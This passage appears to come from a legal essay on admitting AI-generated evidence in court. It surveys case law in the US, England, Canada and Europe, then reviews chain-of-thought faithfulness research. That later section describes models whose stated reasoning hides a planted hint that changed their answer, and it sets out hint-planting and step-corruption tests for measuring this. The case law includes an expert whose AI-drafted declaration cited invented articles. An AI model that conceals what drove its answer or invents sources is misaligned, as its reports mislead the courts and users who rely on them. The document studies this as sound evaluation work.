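Sufficiency originally meant that a system must contain enough knowledge to answer the questions its users will ask. In court, those users include the opposing lawyer. The chatbot's paragraph on spelling leaves out how common the misspelling is, whether the model would have named someone else given other emails, and how it treated the differences between the letters and the emails. Moore and Paris had a related requirement, responsiveness, which meant that a system should be able to answer follow-up questions, and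 without this an explanation is of little use in an adversarial trial.

These requirements suggest a standard under which a system must be "explainable-enough". A court applying it would accept an incomplete explanation, as long as it let the judge assess the system's reliability and let the opponent challenge it. The obvious weakness is that "enough" is vague, so judges could reach opposite conclusions about almost any system, depending on how sceptical they are or how much a fluent expert impresses them.

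A measurement would make the standard less elastic. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* describes a check on whether an explanation of a particular decision matches the system it describes. The examiner uses the explanation to predict what the system will do with an input, and compares the prediction with the system's actual output:

agreement = (inputs on which the explanation predicts the system's output) ÷ (all inputs tried)

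In the letters case, the proposed explanation might be that the model names the builder whenever the letters contain "definately" and open complaints with "for the record". An examiner could prepare 200 versions of the letters, some with both habits, some with one and some with neither. If the explanation correctly predicts the model's answer for 190 of them, agreement is 95%. If it does so for only 110, agreement is 55%, which is little better than guessing between the builder and somebody else. The result depends on which versions the examiner chooses. If the detective's remark is in every prompt, the examiner can't tell from this test how the remark affects the model's answer.

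High agreement would not prove that the model is right about authorship, because a faithful explanation might show that the model relies on a misspelling many people make. But the explanation would show what the answer depended on, and therefore what a study would have to cover, so the judge could tell whether the existing studies are relevant. This seems the most defensible meaning of "enough". It also connects explanation to testing, because the less anyone can say about why the model answered as it did, the more closely the test cases have to match the real case.

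### Rulings that turned on a missing explanation

American courts have not fully adopted any of these theories. Most of their rulings concern witnesses who used a program badly or could not defend it, so a court's reason for admitting or excluding the evidence matters more than the outcome.

In *United States v. Jones*, the government offered maps made by a program called TraX, which used phone records to estimate where a phone had been. According to the maps, the phone must have been on one side of a street and not the other when it made a call or sent a text message. The witness had not developed or studied TraX's algorithms and apparently did not understand them. He also could not discuss the program's reliability, errors or limitations. The court excluded both the maps and his testimony about them under Rule 702.

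Of these rulings, this one comes closest to Jurs and DeVito's position, but the court did not hold that a well-tested program must also be explainable. The witness could give neither an explanation nor an error rate. The court even took the phrase "an indecipherable computer program" from *United States v. Gissantaner*, in which an appeals court admitted the results of DNA software.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in a New York state court, a damages expert used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used, or explain how it reached its output. He insisted that people in his field generally accepted such tools, but named no publication to support this.

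The judge himself asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in a Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. Three attempts gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The figures differ by only about 0.3%, but the judge thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. He also rejected the expert's damages figures for other reasons.

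The missing explanation and the missing prompt did the most to weaken the Copilot evidence in *Weber*, and the judge's experiment weakened it further. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2023) separates validity (how accurately a system does its job) from reliability (how consistently it gives accurate results in similar circumstances). The three differing figures cast doubt on reliability. Three identical figures would not have established validity, since a program can repeat the same wrong answer. An ordinary calculation from the fund's published returns would have been a better check than asking Copilot again.

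The case also weakens the analogy between AI tools and the statistical packages SAS and Stata. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025) suggests that AI tools could gain acceptance as those packages did. But an economist who uses Stata chooses a known formula, and another economist with the same data and commands can reproduce the result. The expert in *Weber* had not kept his prompts and could not name any formula. His testimony was therefore hard to trace and to reproduce, two problems that Williams (2026) lists as specific to AI evidence.

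### Rulings that turned on validation

The DNA software cases are the best evidence that courts will accept testing without a full explanation. In *Gissantaner*, the sample contained DNA from at least three people, and the defendant's alleged share was 7%. A federal trial judge excluded the results of STRmix, a program for analyzing such mixtures, in 2019 because she found too little testing, peer review and acceptance for mixtures of that kind, and no adequate standards for using the program. The appeals court reversed her in 2021. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the admission of results from a competing program, TrueAllele, and held that the validation studies made disclosure of the source code unnecessary. A federal judge in Pennsylvania also admitted TrueAllele results in *United States v. Anderson* (2023).

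According to Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand*, courts admitted these programs where people could compare their output with that of other programs and calculate error rates, and where earlier courts had admitted them. Only the comparisons and error rates are evidence that a program works, since earlier admissions may just show that one judge followed another.

DeVito and Jurs think *Wakefield* and *Anderson* were wrong, and prefer *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to disclose TrueAllele's source code to the defence. The judges were concerned that no outsider had checked whether the program correctly carried out its intended methods. But even if every court followed *Pickett*, it would do little to help the builder. DNA programs follow a statistical model that people designed and published, at least in outline, whereas the chatbot's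 source code would not contain a model of authorship because nobody designed one.

Missing validation also decided *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State. This time the defense offered the evidence, an AI-sharpened version of a bystander's phone video of a shooting. The prosecution's video analyst testified that the software had added detail absent from the original recording. The judge applied the *Frye* test and excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. The judge also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about a process that nobody could peer review (quoted in Garrett, 2025, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*).

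The software's opacity counted against the video, but an explanation alone would not have made the video admissible. A faithful explanation would have shown that the software fills in what similar images usually contain, which is a problem when a jury needs to know what one person did. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* points out that running such a tool again may also change the picture. The defence needed tests showing that the added detail matched reality, and it had none that the judge accepted.

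A bankruptcy court in New York had excluded an AI-written valuation report on similar grounds in *In re Celsius Network* (2023). An expert had a program generate 172 pages about the price of a cryptocurrency within 72 hours. The report cited almost no facts or data and contained errors, including repeated paragraphs, and the judge found no standards controlling how the program worked. The expert had not checked the report, so this was partly a case of careless use too.

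### Rulings that turned on careless use

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state's expert on AI and misinformation submitted a declaration that cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while drafting it. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. The expert could have found the errors by looking up the articles, so explaining why GPT-4o invents references would have made no difference.

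The court in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* was more lenient. An Anthropic data scientist had cited a real article with a false title and false author names, and the judge attributed the errors to AI. Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* reports that the judge struck the affected part of the declaration and counted the mistake against the data scientist's credibility, but kept the rest. The difference in outcome makes sense if the court can separate the faulty passage from the expert's own work.

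In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), a federal judge refused to exclude an expert who had consulted ChatGPT. The plaintiff blamed his injury on the design of a splitting maul, a heavy tool for splitting wood. After writing his report, the plaintiff's expert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head to a handle, and the answer matched his opinion. The judge reasoned that the opinion came from long experience and that the expert had not used ChatGPT to write the report.

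The ruling is sensible, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT is reliable. The expert's opinion could stand because it did not depend on the chatbot. If he told the jury that ChatGPT had confirmed it, he would be offering the chatbot's opinion as well, and someone should then ask how much weight its agreement deserves. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) advises lawyers to find out whether their experts used generative AI and to check the work before submitting it. This is good advice for catching false citations, but following it would not establish whether a chatbot can identify the author of a letter.

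The detective in the letters case most resembles the witness in *Jones*, because he can repeat what the program produced but cannot explain it or say how often it is wrong. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that courts may exclude even a qualified expert who relies blindly on an AI tool. A linguist would have a much better chance of getting the evidence admitted if they had kept the prompt, repeated the comparison without the detective's remark and measured the model's errors on similar letters.

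Some litigants are already trying to defend a method of this more careful kind. In a San Francisco case, a group of authors offered an expert in training and using language models who had relied on one for testing. Mealey's *Authors* reports that they argued this "LLM-as-judge" method, in which a model grades or classifies material, easily meets the standard for admission. Such an expert may know far more about a model's weaknesses than the detective does, but the judge would still need to know how often the model's grades were right on material like that in the case.

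## What courts in England, Canada and Europe require

An American prosecutor has to persuade a judge to admit the letters comparison, and the judge may or may not apply the expert reliability test. An English prosecutor would start with an advantage, because English courts presume that a computer was working properly. In Canada, the prosecutor would have to show that the jury needs the opinion. In Germany or France, few rules would exclude the comparison, but the judges would have to explain in writing why they believed it. European law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, which is easily mistaken for a rule of evidence.

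### The English presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

England once had the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party offering a computer-produced document had to show that there was no reasonable ground to think misuse had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, concluding that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time.

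The defence can rebut the presumption that software worked correctly by showing that it may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that it did not. In practice, it is difficult for the defence to show a possible malfunction. In a foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a minister sums up the law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

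Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls at branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting, and courts convicted hundreds on evidence that the Ministry now accepts was false. The barrister Paul Marshall explained in Computer Weekly that the presumption left defendants to describe Horizon's problems to the jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The best evidence of those problems was in the error records of Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon. In a 2019 civil case, a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

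The presumption is harder to interpret for a language model. Horizon was supposed to keep correct accounts, so a false shortfall meant it was not working. A model that names the wrong author may be working as its developer intended. The presumption should therefore help the prosecutor prove only that the printout records what the model generated. A court that took it to mean the model's answer was probably right would repeat the mistake made with Horizon, and language models are less predictable than Horizon was.

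### What followed the 2025 call for evidence

The Ministry's call for evidence, which closed on April 15, 2025, proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, accounting programs and automated fraud detection. The reform would not apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records, and the Ministry's examples were text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports. It would clearly cover the letters comparison and exclude the builder's emails. But some of the Ministry's excluded examples can involve more than capturing or recording. A breathalyser calculates its reading, and phone extraction software can also pick out a suspect's key contacts, as Roth's example of Cellebrite showed.

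Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law. The law reform charity JUSTICE had briefed Parliament on an early version of their amendment, as it recounts in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The later version, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The main practical objection to section 69 was that the prosecution had to prove that every computer worked, and the amendment would have avoided this.

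The sponsors withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026, after the minister indicated that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, gave her the benefit of the doubt but said the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable remained. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it. Removing the presumption would not have solved that problem, because the builder could make the prosecutor prove reliability and still have no means of checking the proof.

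The rule changes under discussion are narrower than the amendment. According to the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts concern compliance with existing hearsay law when a single computer system holds both information that people entered and information that the system generated. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the parts on hearsay or expert evidence.

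The hearsay law could still help the builder. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's statement of fact depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. The detective told the model that the 400 emails were the builder's, so the prosecutor would probably have to prove that they were. Proving this would not show that the model can recognise an author.

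### How English judges assess expert opinion

If the prosecutor calls a linguist who relied on the model, the ordinary English law on expert opinion applies as well. The Court of Appeal asked in *R v Dlugosz* (2013) whether there was a sufficiently reliable scientific basis for the evidence. The Criminal Practice Directions, which the head of the judiciary issues, list factors for judges to consider:

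- the extent and quality of the data, and the validity of the methods used to obtain them
- whether the expert properly explains how safe any inference is
- whether the opinion takes account of the method's precision and margin of uncertainty
- whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and what they thought of it
- how far the opinion depends on material outside the expert's own field
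- whether the expert had complete information and considered all of it
- where the opinion falls within the range of expert views, and why the expert prefers it
- whether the expert followed established practice, or explained any departure from it

Much of this resembles *Daubert*. The factor about the expert's own field would be a particular problem for the linguist, who knows about spelling habits but probably cannot vouch for a neural network, so the prosecutor might need a second expert to testify about the model.

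English courts sometimes admit expert opinion that has no statistics behind it. In *Dlugosz* the court allowed experts to evaluate mixed DNA samples from experience, as long as the jury understood the limits of their opinions. An experienced linguist might therefore persuade an English judge to admit an opinion without a measured error rate. The same leniency should not extend to a chatbot, because it has no experience that the defence can question.

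Procedural reform is unlikely to make the test for admitting expert evidence stricter. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine admissibility, because that remains a matter for the common law. It favoured requiring experts to state in their reports whether any regulator supervises them, but postponed a final decision.

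### Necessity and reliability in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada set four requirements for expert opinion in *R. v. Mohan* (1994). The evidence must be relevant, it must be necessary to assist the judge or jury, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. The Court required necessity because it thought helpfulness was too low a standard. The opinion must supply information that is probably beyond the jurors' own knowledge and experience.

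On this basis, a Canadian judge could exclude an opinion that only points out the shared misspelling, but admit one on how rare the misspelling is. The chatbot's answer only points out the misspelling, so the prosecutor would do better with a linguist who had counted how often it appears in a large collection of writing.

Novel science must also meet a reliability threshold. In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court used the *Daubert* factors to assess a psychiatrist's opinion that the accused did not fit the profile of the likely offender. Therapists already used one of the tests behind the opinion to treat known offenders, but the Court considered its use in court novel and upheld the exclusion of the evidence. By the same reasoning, the prosecutor could not rely on a language model's success at drafting and summarising to show that it can identify authors. The Court confirmed in *White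 Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015) that when an opinion passes these tests, the judge must still decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks to the trial.

Canada has no single law on AI in the courts. As of June 2026, existing statutes such as the Canada Evidence Act still applied, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas*. The Act's provision on electronic records resembles the rule that England repealed. A party can establish the integrity of an electronic record with evidence that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. As in England, such evidence does little to show whether an opinion in the record is right.

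In 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, published non-binding guidance on how existing evidence law applies to AI. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee, describes how the guidance separates evidence whose use of AI the party discloses, fabricated material that a party presents as genuine, and documents prepared with AI's help. The main concern with fabricated material is authenticity. When a witness adopts a document that AI helped to write, the main concern is accountability, so the witness should be able to separate personal knowledge from what the software wrote.

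The letters comparison counts as disclosed AI evidence, for which the main concern is reliability. Lee reports that judges should ask whether specialists accept the tool, whether its method can be explained and tested, what its error rates are and whether a human supervised it. The witness should also be able to explain how the AI shaped the result. The detective would struggle with nearly all of these points. For identification tools such as facial recognition, the guidance also covers known biases and independent validation, and it warns that technology can seem more precise than it is.

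It also advises judges to listen for phrases such as "I have no reason to doubt it", which may show that a witness has a file but cannot vouch for its contents. The detective could truthfully say this about the chatbot's answer without knowing whether it was right.

Canadian courts expect a challenge to have some basis. Lee's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (CANTECH Law, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, in which a man on trial for assaulting a police officer questioned the authenticity of the officer's body camera footage. The judge accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected the unsupported claim of manipulation. The builder would have a stronger basis for a challenge if he could show that the chatbot's answer changed when the detective's remark was removed.

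### Free evaluation of evidence in continental Europe

The European Union has no general code of evidence for its members' courts. Most continental systems follow the principle of free evaluation, under which no rule fixes in advance how much weight a kind of evidence carries. Article 427 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure generally allows any type of proof and lets judges decide according to their personal conviction. Section 261 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to decide according to its free conviction, based on the whole trial.

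A German court could therefore consider the chatbot's answer without anything like a Rule 702 hearing, and could appoint its own expert to examine the comparison. If it convicted the builder, it would have to give written reasons, and a higher court could overturn the judgment if those reasons had gaps or contradicted established scientific knowledge. The judges would thus have to do some of the explaining themselves, because the program's answer would be a poor reason to convict if they could not say why it should be believed.

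*The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes how Bulgarian courts have handled computer evidence. In a phishing fraud dispute, a Sofia court compared app logs, text messages and device records with the findings of a court-appointed technical expert, and used the sequence of events to judge how careless the customer had been. In an election case, the Constitutional Court considered expert analysis covering 1,768 polling stations but did not accept fragments of data from voting machines' memory without the matching official records. These courts could check one record against another, but the letters case has no comparable second record of who wrote the letters, so other evidence against the builder would matter more.

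In the Lords, Lord Arbuthnot read from a letter in which the minister said that digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. The German description fits speed cameras and other approved measuring devices, but it is less convincing for a detective's improvised use of a chatbot, which no such protocol covers.

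### The chance to challenge electronic evidence

The European Court of Human Rights sets a minimum standard of fairness for the whole Council of Europe, which includes Britain and Türkiye as well as the EU states. *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from the app's server, but the teacher did not receive the raw data about him, and the courts did not respond to his request for an independent examination.

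The Court said that national law determines which evidence is admissible, and it accepted that the authorities might have good reasons to withhold raw data. But the Turkish courts had not explained the refusal to disclose the data or provided enough safeguards to make up for it. The teacher therefore had no genuine opportunity to challenge the evidence, and his trial was unfair. The Court also objected that Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, including the required intent.

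This would help the builder most if a court refused, without good reason, to let his expert see the prompt or rerun the comparison. It would not require the prosecutor to explain every calculation in the model. It also would not exclude the comparison merely because the model was opaque, if the defence could test the comparison effectively by other means.

### The right to have a decision explained

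Suppose the city had cancelled the builder's contract because an automated system rated him a bad risk. He might have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For certain decisions made solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

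A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert advising a Vienna court thought she should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

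The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used, even if the system was complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

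That is an explanation by intervention, similar to rerunning the letters comparison with the misspelling corrected. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did. However, the woman could understand such an explanation without being able to verify it. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

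The ruling would give the builder little help at his criminal trial. The GDPR does not cover police investigations of crime, which fall under a separate EU directive. Also, a judge who convicts after hearing evidence has not made a solely automated decision. If the builder obtained an explanation of the city's score, he could offer it as evidence, but the court would still decide what it proved.

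Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes tools intended to help police evaluate the reliability of evidence, but a general chatbot that a detective happens to use may not qualify.

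Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems classed as high-risk, and people may find it hard to enforce before the postponed rules take effect. Even then, it would require the police to explain the part an AI system played in their decision, but it would not stop a court from relying on an output that nobody could explain.

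## Testing whether the model's stated reasoning caused its answer

The detective's printout already contains an explanation, since the model gave two reasons for naming the builder. Researchers use the terms "chain of thought" and "stated reasoning" for the steps that a language model writes before or with its answer. A lawyer usually sees this explanation first because it comes with the output at no extra cost.

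The model may have written far more than the detective saw. Many current models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer the user. Companies often show users only a summary of the trace, or none of it.

A model's stated reasoning can affect its answer because the text it has already written becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Once it has written that both letters contain "definately", some conclusions become more probable. But the model may still have named the builder because of the detective's remark and written the comparison to support that answer. Nobody can tell which happened by reading the explanation, so an examiner needs to run an experiment.

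### The four conditions applied to the letters

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. A model's stated reasoning can meet some of them and fail others, so an examiner needs more than one test.

| Condition | What it requires in the letters case | A result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | The step about "definately" affects the answer | The examiner reverses that step and the model names the builder just as often |
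| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the comparison of writing habits | The model names whoever the prompt calls the suspect, and writes a comparison to match |
| Completeness | The reasoning mentions every important cause | The detective's remark changes the answer, but the reasoning leaves it out |
| Soundness | The shared habits support the conclusion | The misspelling turns out to be common |

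Reasoning that fails a condition can still be useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. The final answer is right, but the model cannot have reached it by the steps it described. They call such reasoning partially useful. They consider reasoning that a model writes to justify a hinted answer worse, because it describes a process that did not determine the answer.

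A careful reader can check whether the stated reasoning is sound without running an experiment. A language model can do this faster, but it can raise many false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied questions without planted hints. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own reasoning on 69 questions. It flagged all 13 cases in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but it also flagged 40 others.

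### Planting the detective's note

The most common test for completeness is to plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it. For the letters, the hint is a note that names the suspect. An examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 200 sets of letters and emails by other people, similar in length and style to the real ones.
2. Run each comparison without a note and record the answer.
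3. Run it again with a note saying that the police suspect the owner of the emails. The note should be worded and placed like the detective's remark.
4. Count the answers that moved, meaning that the model named the suspect only when the note was there.
5. Read the reasoning behind those answers and count how often it gives the note as a reason.

Suppose 80 answers move to the suspect, and 20 of those 80 explanations mention the note:

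acknowledgement rate = (moved answers whose reasoning mentions the note) ÷ (all moved answers) = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

With only 80 moved answers, the model's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 17% to 36%.

Some of the 80 answers would have changed anyway, since two runs of the same prompt can differ. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without giving it any clue. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a clue to the right answer, a careless examiner would have attributed all 16 changes to the clue.

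To correct for this, the examiner runs the 200 comparisons a second time without the note. Suppose 30 answers move to the suspect in that run. The note then accounts for about 80 − 30 = 50 of the moves, and the corrected rate is:

corrected acknowledgement rate = 20 ÷ (80 − 30) = 40%

This figure is the most favourable to the model because it assumes that all 20 explanations mentioning the note belong to answers that the note changed. Even on that assumption, the reasoning for about 30 of those 50 answers left out the note. METR's method was stricter, keeping only questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. The examiner could likewise keep only comparisons in which the model never named the suspect in ten runs without the note.

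When the acknowledgement rate is low, a model's failure to mention the note is only weak evidence that the note had no effect. Suppose that in another 40 of the 200 comparisons the model named the suspect both with and without the note, and never mentioned the note. Ignoring changes due to chance, the note made the difference in 80 of the 120 answers that named the suspect, or 67%. Of those 120 answers, 100 did not mention the note, and it made the difference in 60 of them, or 60%. So if a prosecutor tells the jury that the model never mentioned the detective's suspicion, that fact lowers the probability that the suspicion changed the answer only from 67% to 60%.

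### How often models mention what influenced them

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

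In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and gave them to models built to write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Across 10,276 moved answers, the share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have moved by chance. Chance probably explains fewer of these moves than in METR's repeated runs, though, because every hint pointed to a wrong answer and Young used a setting meant to remove randomness.

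How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method searched for telltale phrases, then used a vote of three other models to settle unclear cases. The first method gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% and the second 82.6%. For the hint most like a detective's note, which said that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. An examiner in the letters case should decide before the test whether a passing mention of the police's suspicion counts as acknowledgement, and show the other side the rule.

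DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young suggests the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his scoring was broader, and the developer may have updated the model. Whatever the reason, a lawyer cannot assume that a model's published rate applies to a different prompt.

Using only wrong hints in the test may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the detective suspected the right man, the model's reasoning might be less likely to mention the note. The examiner's 200 comparisons should therefore include many in which the suspect did write the letters.

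These rates mostly describe reasoning traces, which a jury may never see. When Young searched for words related to the hints, he found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, he found them in 93% of traces and no answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. If the detective saved only the final answer, the builder's lawyer won't have the text most likely to mention his remark.

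Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including commercial chatbots, in December 2025. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Among the commercial models, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with Young's because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect, and leaving out such a hint does not make the reasoning incomplete.

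Mehta also told the models to look for hints and report them. They reported every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. That rate may be too high, since the scoring looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", which could also appear in a statement that there was no hint. But telling a model to disclose outside influences clearly changes what it writes, and in Mehta's tests it also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. The builder's lawyer could get the model to blame the detective's remark by asking about it, and the prosecutor could fairly object that the question prompted the answer.

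Where a hint appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including very large ones from 2026 such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model about matters of opinion, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave it information about the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in a file that the model appeared to have retrieved. Some versions stated the leaning outright, while others left the model to infer it from raw emails or notes.

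All 15 models disclosed that they were fitting the answer to the user's views less often when the information came from a file. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the leaning. Gema and colleagues combined influence and silence in one measure:

undisclosed influence = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

In the example with 200 comparisons, undisclosed influence is 40% × 75% = 30%, leaving chance moves aside. The measure is useful in court because a model that never discloses the influence of hints does little harm if hints rarely change its answers. For every model, undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a file. If the detective had uploaded a case file naming the builder as the suspect, the model's reasoning might well have been even less likely to mention it. But opinion questions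 differ from authorship questions, so the examiner should run both versions of the letters test.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests may mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one, since any short text leaves out most of what happened inside a model. This is a fair criticism of studies that treat silence about a hint as proof that the rest of the reasoning is false. The model might have relied on both the detective's suspicion and the misspelling. But if the suspicion changed the answer, the builder needs to know about it, whether researchers call the omission unfaithful or incomplete. A high acknowledgement rate shows that the model usually mentions the suspicion, but not that the misspelling had any effect.

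### Cutting and corrupting the steps

To test whether the misspelling step mattered, an examiner can change that step in the model's written reasoning and have the model finish from there. The edited step could say, for example, that the letters spell "definitely" correctly. If the model still names the builder as often and as confidently, the original step was probably irrelevant. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, cutting reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

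Paraphrasing a reasoning step serves as a control. If rewording the step without changing its meaning alters the answer as much as reversing its meaning does, the model is reacting to the edit itself and not to the content.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. They compared the model's score for the right answer with its score for the strongest wrong one, and called the difference the margin:

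loss of confidence = (margin with intact reasoning − margin with corrupted reasoning) ÷ (size of the intact margin) × 100

In the letters case, the right answer is unknown, so the examiner would use the score for the builder instead. Suppose reversing the misspelling step reduced the margin from 4 to 1, a loss of 75%, while paraphrasing the step reduced it only to 3.9, a loss of 2.5%. The step's content would then seem to matter.

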